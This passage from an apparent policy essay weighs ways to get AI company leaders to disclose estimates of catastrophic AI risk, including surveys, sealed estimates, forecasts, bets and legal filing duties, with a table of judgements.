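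The direction in which refusals bias the results depends on the design. Leaders with alarming views have the most to lose from named, sealed estimates. Scored forecasts would put off those who expect to be wrong or who cannot answer without revealing their plans. Bets would attract people with strong opinions and few shares. But refusing is not a reliable sign of what a leader thinks. SpaceXAI was the only company that stayed away from the New York hearing, though its owner, Musk, has been unusually willing to give numbers.

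Companies can also send a substitute, as they all did in New York. An organiser should therefore invite people by name and say in advance that a statement from the press office will count as a refusal. The list of names needs regular updating because leaders change jobs. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hassabis is no longer Google DeepMind's chief executive and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

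Publicly criticising leaders who refuse to give an estimate might get them all to respond, but their answers might be worthless. When sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers become suspicious of any who stay silent, so most sellers disclose it. A leader can't prove that his estimate is honest, so under pressure to answer he could say 1% whatever he believed.

### Rivals, hosts and legal duties

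Leaders would be more likely to take part if their rivals did too. If one chief executive put the chance of disaster at 10% and a competitor called such talk scaremongering, a business customer might hesitate to buy from the first company. Publishing everyone's estimates at once would spread the risk of losing customers across the companies. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators suggests that leaders find it easier to accept an obligation when a competitor shares it, though he may also have wanted to avoid looking less careful than Amodei.

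An organiser could ask each leader privately how many others must take part before he will. Suppose five leaders require zero, one, two, three and five others, and a sixth refuses outright. The organiser can go ahead with the first four. The fifth stays out because only four others would join him, but he could take part if he lowered his requirement to four. Asking the same people publicly, one at a time, might produce nothing, because a leader who needs three others would refuse if asked first.

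The leaders would also have to trust whoever held their answers. They may suspect that a group campaigning against superintelligence would use a high estimate in its campaign. METR knows the companies well, but two researchers who recently joined it from Google DeepMind and Anthropic have publicly warned that AI is moving too fast. Embedded evaluators already handle company secrets and could ask for an estimate in private. But they need the company's cooperation, so they might hesitate to press a chief executive who refused.

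A federal statistical agency could offer stronger protection. If it promises to use answers only for statistics, American law forbids it from releasing them in identifiable form for other purposes without consent. Employees who break this rule can face up to five years in prison. The agency might refuse to publish a mean from so few people, but it could perhaps report whether at least half of the leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. A court might still be able to obtain a copy kept in the company's own files.

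The New York hearing suggests that a legal duty would do more to make companies attend than to make them give estimates. Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, while Meta had confirmed earlier. SpaceXAI ignored a subpoena, and Menin said that the council would go to court. The four companies that attended all avoided giving a figure. A law would have to ask for a probability explicitly, and the companies could challenge that requirement under the First Amendment.

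Leaders who want regulation might welcome a duty they would not take on alone, because it would also bind their competitors. Amodei's request for compulsory risk assessments is the closest any of them has come to asking for structured disclosure. The companies would probably argue for giving the assessment in words rather than numbers.

### A judgement on each design

The last column of the table estimates whether at least four of six chief executives of leading AI companies would give a number for a defined event and deadline if a credible host asked them in 2027. These estimates are judgements based on the leaders' conduct and incentives, and no survey supports them. For scored forecasts, the number would be a forecast of a nearer event, and for bets, it would be the terms the leader accepts.

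| Design | What a leader must do | Main costs | Nearest precedent for acceptance | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous or confidential survey | Give one number in private | A leak, a subpoena, or identification by subtraction | 119 chief executives, mostly outside AI, answered Yale's poll unnamed | About even if the host publishes only a count above a threshold, and less likely if it publishes the mean |
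| Sealed estimates | Publish a number and reasons at the same time as rivals | Headlines, political complaints and a signed record | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement, which had no number | Unlikely, perhaps one chance in five even if rivals take part |
| Scored forecasts | Forecast dozens of events a year | Several hours, a public record of mistakes and clues to company plans | Staff of leading labs answer the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Unlikely for chief executives, more plausible for heads of safety |
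| Money stakes | Risk personal money on a defined event | Insider trading rules and bad publicity | None among lab leaders, though Google's staff traded in an internal market | Very unlikely |
| Confidential filing | Sign an estimate for a regulator | Penalties for false statements and possible restrictions | Companies file risk reports under the European code, but may use words | Likely if a law demands a number and survives in court, otherwise unlikely |

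The estimate for anonymous surveys is the least certain. Most of the chief executives in the Yale poll risked nothing by giving a frightening answer, but lab leaders would be answering about their own products. Altman and Ibrahim also refuse because they doubt that anyone can know the number, and anonymity wouldn't remove that doubt. Letting respondents give a wide range might persuade one or two more lab leaders to answer.

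Heads of safety are better candidates for scored forecasts because their work already involves predicting what models will be able to do and which safeguards might fail. They would still need their employer's permission, which a company worried about lawsuits could refuse. A host could start with questions about the whole industry that reveal little about any one company's plans, and ask for catastrophe estimates only after several companies had taken part for a year.
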